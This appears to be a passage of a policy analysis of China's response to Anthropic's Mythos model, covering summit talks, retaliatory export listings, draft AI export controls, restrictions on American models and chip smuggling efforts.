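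The visit produced firmer results on trade. The two sides extended a trade truce by two months, to January 2027. China promised to buy American coal, and a new joint Board of Trade is to recommend lower tariffs on up to $30 billion of goods in each direction. But The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) cites analysts who thought the AI channel would matter more in the long run. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that Beijing had bought the soybeans it promised earlier but was behind on $17 billion of other farm goods, and that US officials complained of short deliveries of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets and many weapons.

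Xi therefore had enough reasons other than Mythos to visit Washington. Beijing was also evidently willing to discuss AI before the model existed. In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This does not refute Bessent, because the United States led in AI then too.

A concession from Beijing would support Bessent's view more than another meeting would. In return for chips or access, for example, Beijing could promise to stop its companies from distilling American models or to keep the most dangerous weights private. No published result of the 2026 talks includes such a concession. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected in November would be useful, but it would help both countries about equally.

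A better test of Beijing's motives will come when a Chinese company has a model as good at hacking as Mythos. Beijing's interest in talks should fade then if it is talking because the US is ahead. But if its reason is that accidents and criminal hackers threaten both countries, it should carry on, and may even talk more freely as an equal.

### Countermeasures and their triggers

Beijing already had a routine for punishing foreign companies before Anthropic announced Mythos. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) keeps a list of entities to which Chinese firms may not sell dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It added three US entities in September 2025 (MOFCOM, 2025) and ten more in June 2026. That month, according to The Next Web, Beijing put export controls on two American rare-earth firms, which were presumably among the ten.

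| Date | What Beijing did | Stated reason or reported trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2025 | Banned dual-use exports to three US entities | China's national security |
| 22 June 2026 | Banned dual-use exports to ten US entities and government purchases of products from 46 US companies | Washington's additions to its list of "Chinese military companies" |
| 24 July 2026 | Put 14 EU entities on the export restricted list | EU sanctions on 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong |
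| 27 July 2026 | Threatened "all necessary measures" | US threats to sanction Chinese AI companies over distillation |
| By early August 2026 | Drafted sanctions and export-list options against US AI companies | For use if Washington acted first |

The June measures followed the Pentagon's decision to add Alibaba and the carmaker BYD to its list of companies with military links. MOFCOM (2026) gave that list as the reason and described the American targets as "military-related enterprises". The dispute had some connection to AI, since Alibaba is one of China's leading AI developers, but BYD's inclusion suggests that the Pentagon had wider concerns.

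The July measure against 14 European companies was unrelated to AI. MOFCOM (2026) imposed it in response to EU sanctions on 14 Chinese companies, announced a day earlier in a package aimed at Russia. The matching numbers suggest that when a foreign government blacklists Chinese companies, Beijing blacklists some of that government's companies in return. Anthropic's refusal to sell Mythos put no Chinese company on a blacklist, so it gave Beijing no obvious reason to retaliate in this way.

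Beijing's warning of 27 July came closest to a dispute about models. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, US officials accused it of distilling American models, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by Georgetown University's CSET, calls the warning China's first direct reply to the accusations. The commerce ministry denied the charge, accused many US companies of distilling Chinese models themselves, and called the American threats "a typical form of AI hegemonism". It also cited nearly 200 US start-ups that had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

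In its statement, the ministry defended the right of Chinese companies to sell what they had built. It did not ask for access to Mythos or any other American model, or complain of lacking it. Its threat was standard language. On the same day, the ministry protested against a new 12.5% US tariff on Chinese goods and reserved the right to take "all necessary measures" over that as well, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

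The options that officials were drafting in August would have been the first measures aimed specifically at American AI companies. They were to be used only if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies, so even these would have been retaliation for sanctions, not for exclusion from American models. The Next Web observes that a listing would do Anthropic little harm, because the company does not operate in China. Glasswing members with large sales in China, such as Apple, would have much more to lose, but the reported options concern AI developers.

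So far, the record gives little support to the prediction that exclusion from models provokes retaliation. It fits the more ordinary expectation that Beijing answers one listing with another. It cannot test the theory of preventive action, which concerns sabotage and war. A Chinese penalty on OpenAI or Anthropic soon after a new restriction on models would support the prediction of retaliation if no new sanction, tariff or chip rule could explain it. Any countermeasure this winter will be hard to attribute to a restriction on models, because Washington's rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November, Washington blacklisted Megaspeed four days later, and the trade truce expires in January.

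### Limits on China's own models

Beijing has also considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced AI models, including unreleased ones. The commerce ministry led meetings on this with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in the weeks before 8 July, three people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The participants discussed limits on both closed and open models. One of the three people said officials also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, and controlling who may fund Chinese AI start-ups.

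Two of the people linked the talks to official worry about Mythos. Keeping Chinese models at home does not protect a Chinese bank from an American model, but the link makes sense if Beijing concluded from Mythos that a frontier model can be a weapon and that a state should not let its companies give weapons away.

Beijing was also acting on a worry about losing companies and technology to the United States, which almost certainly predated the Mythos announcement. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China. Investigators also looked into whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export law. A case of that size takes longer than the few weeks between the announcement and the end of April.

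The talks led to a draft rule on 16 October. The commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. According to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), the criteria for large models include at least 2 trillion parameters, a global top-ten place in rankings that the draft does not name, and training that used 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. About 30,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed could do that much work in three months.

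The draft would require Chinese companies to get permission to move such technology abroad, but not to sell access to it through a website, app or API. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that Beijing wants to keep research and intellectual property in China while selling access abroad. Anthropic sells its models in much the same way, and foreign customers of Chinese companies would face the same risk of a shutdown.

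The October draft is more lenient towards open-weight models than the July talks had suggested. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed tiers under which the most sensitive frontier models would stay private or inside China. The draft instead offers automatic licences for open-source releases, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls do not cover technology that is already public. On 22 October Yuyuantantian, the account linked to state television, announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad.

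TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, on Hugging Face in early November. The model was well over the draft's threshold, and the draft was still open for public comment. Beijing let anyone, including Americans, have its best open model. Either it values the foreign customers and influence that open models bring more than it fears giving the technology away, or it saw little danger in this particular model.

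Beijing had some reason to think K3.1 Pro was safe to release. Moonshot had limited the model's hacking ability and said it did not want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that China's draft export rules would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. Moonshot announced its limits eight days after the draft appeared, too soon for the draft to have shaped the model's training, though the company may have known what officials were thinking.

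This last part of the draft most closely resembles American policy on Mythos. If the final rule keeps it, and officials apply it to general models that are very good at finding flaws, a Chinese equivalent of Mythos might stay in China. Russian developers would then have access to neither model.

Mythos therefore probably influenced the controls on hacking tools, but it explains less of the rest of the draft. The other 17 technologies come from biomedicine and solar power, where China wants to protect an industrial lead, and the AI entries serve that purpose too.

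### Giving up American models and chips

Alibaba told its employees to stop using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10 July, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). Anthropic's rules already forbade them to use it. The ban could have been a gesture of independence, a precaution against leaks or a way to avoid another accusation of distillation like the one Anthropic made in June. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* reports that China's Ministry of State Security has also warned people about the risks of using models such as Fable through the grey market. The government would probably not have issued this warning if it thought access to American models was indispensable.

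China was trying to replace American chips long before Mythos. Beijing set out its industrial ambitions in the "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015 and a national AI strategy of 2017. In April 2025 Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo that China should master the core technologies of AI and build hardware and software under its own control. The current five-year plan ranks AI first among frontier technologies, ahead of quantum computing and nuclear fusion, according to CNAS (2026). Officials work on these plans long before publishing them, so Mythos is very unlikely to be the reason AI ranks first.

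Beijing still wants American chips. After the US issued guidance in May on chip purchases through foreign subsidiaries, commerce ministry spokesperson He Yongqian protested that Washington was using national security as a pretext (CGTN, 2026). If Beijing cared only about independence, it might have welcomed the extra customers for Huawei.

Chinese intelligence officers have reportedly also tried to get around the controls. In November the New York Times reported that the Ministry of State Security had made advanced chips a priority and set up a working group under the minister, Chen Yixin. The group helps Chinese companies acquire and smuggle chips, and collects intelligence on the industry's supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026). The Times relied on serving and former security officials from Asia, the United States and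 Europe. Several of their governments compete with China, but sources on three continents are harder to dismiss than the single anonymous source behind some of the Mythos stories.

The Hitavada's *China's spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026) reports that the campaign has run for at least two years. Chen named Mythos as a danger in September, but he had been trying to obtain the means of building such models since at least late 2024, well over a year before Anthropic had one. American chip controls are the obvious cause. The campaign is also a poor example of self-reliance, since a country that smuggles Nvidia's chips still depends on Nvidia.

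### Whether independence is getting closer

American restrictions may so far have slowed China's AI companies more than they have reduced their dependence on American technology. Moonshot estimates that the interval between its major releases could double, and Z.ai is having trouble developing its next model, GLM-5.5, according to Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026). GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K4 may both slip into 2027. The report attributes the delays to the shortage of advanced chips and to the measures American companies have taken against distillation. Exclusion from American models therefore contributes to the delay, though nobody outside the laboratories can say how much. The companies also have a reason to stress the damage if they hope for looser controls or more help from Beijing.

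Exclusion from US models could delay China now and still speed its independence later, because companies that cannot copy or buy have to invent. Crediting exclusion with that result would require evidence that China had started new work on Mythos's particular capabilities. Reuters reports that Mythos has prompted Chinese companies to seek their own versions, and Zhou Hongyi called for one in June. State funding for a Chinese model that finds and repairs flaws, or a final export rule that kept such a model in China, would be stronger evidence. A Chinese refusal of American access, if Washington or Anthropic offered it, would be clearer still, because the request in Singapore suggests that someone in China would have accepted in April.

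The approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips are already a test of whether China puts self-reliance first. If Beijing tells Alibaba and Tencent not to buy them, it is accepting weaker models for the sake of independence. If the companies buy all they can get, they are still trying to catch up by the quickest route, and Kimi K4 will probably be trained on American chips.
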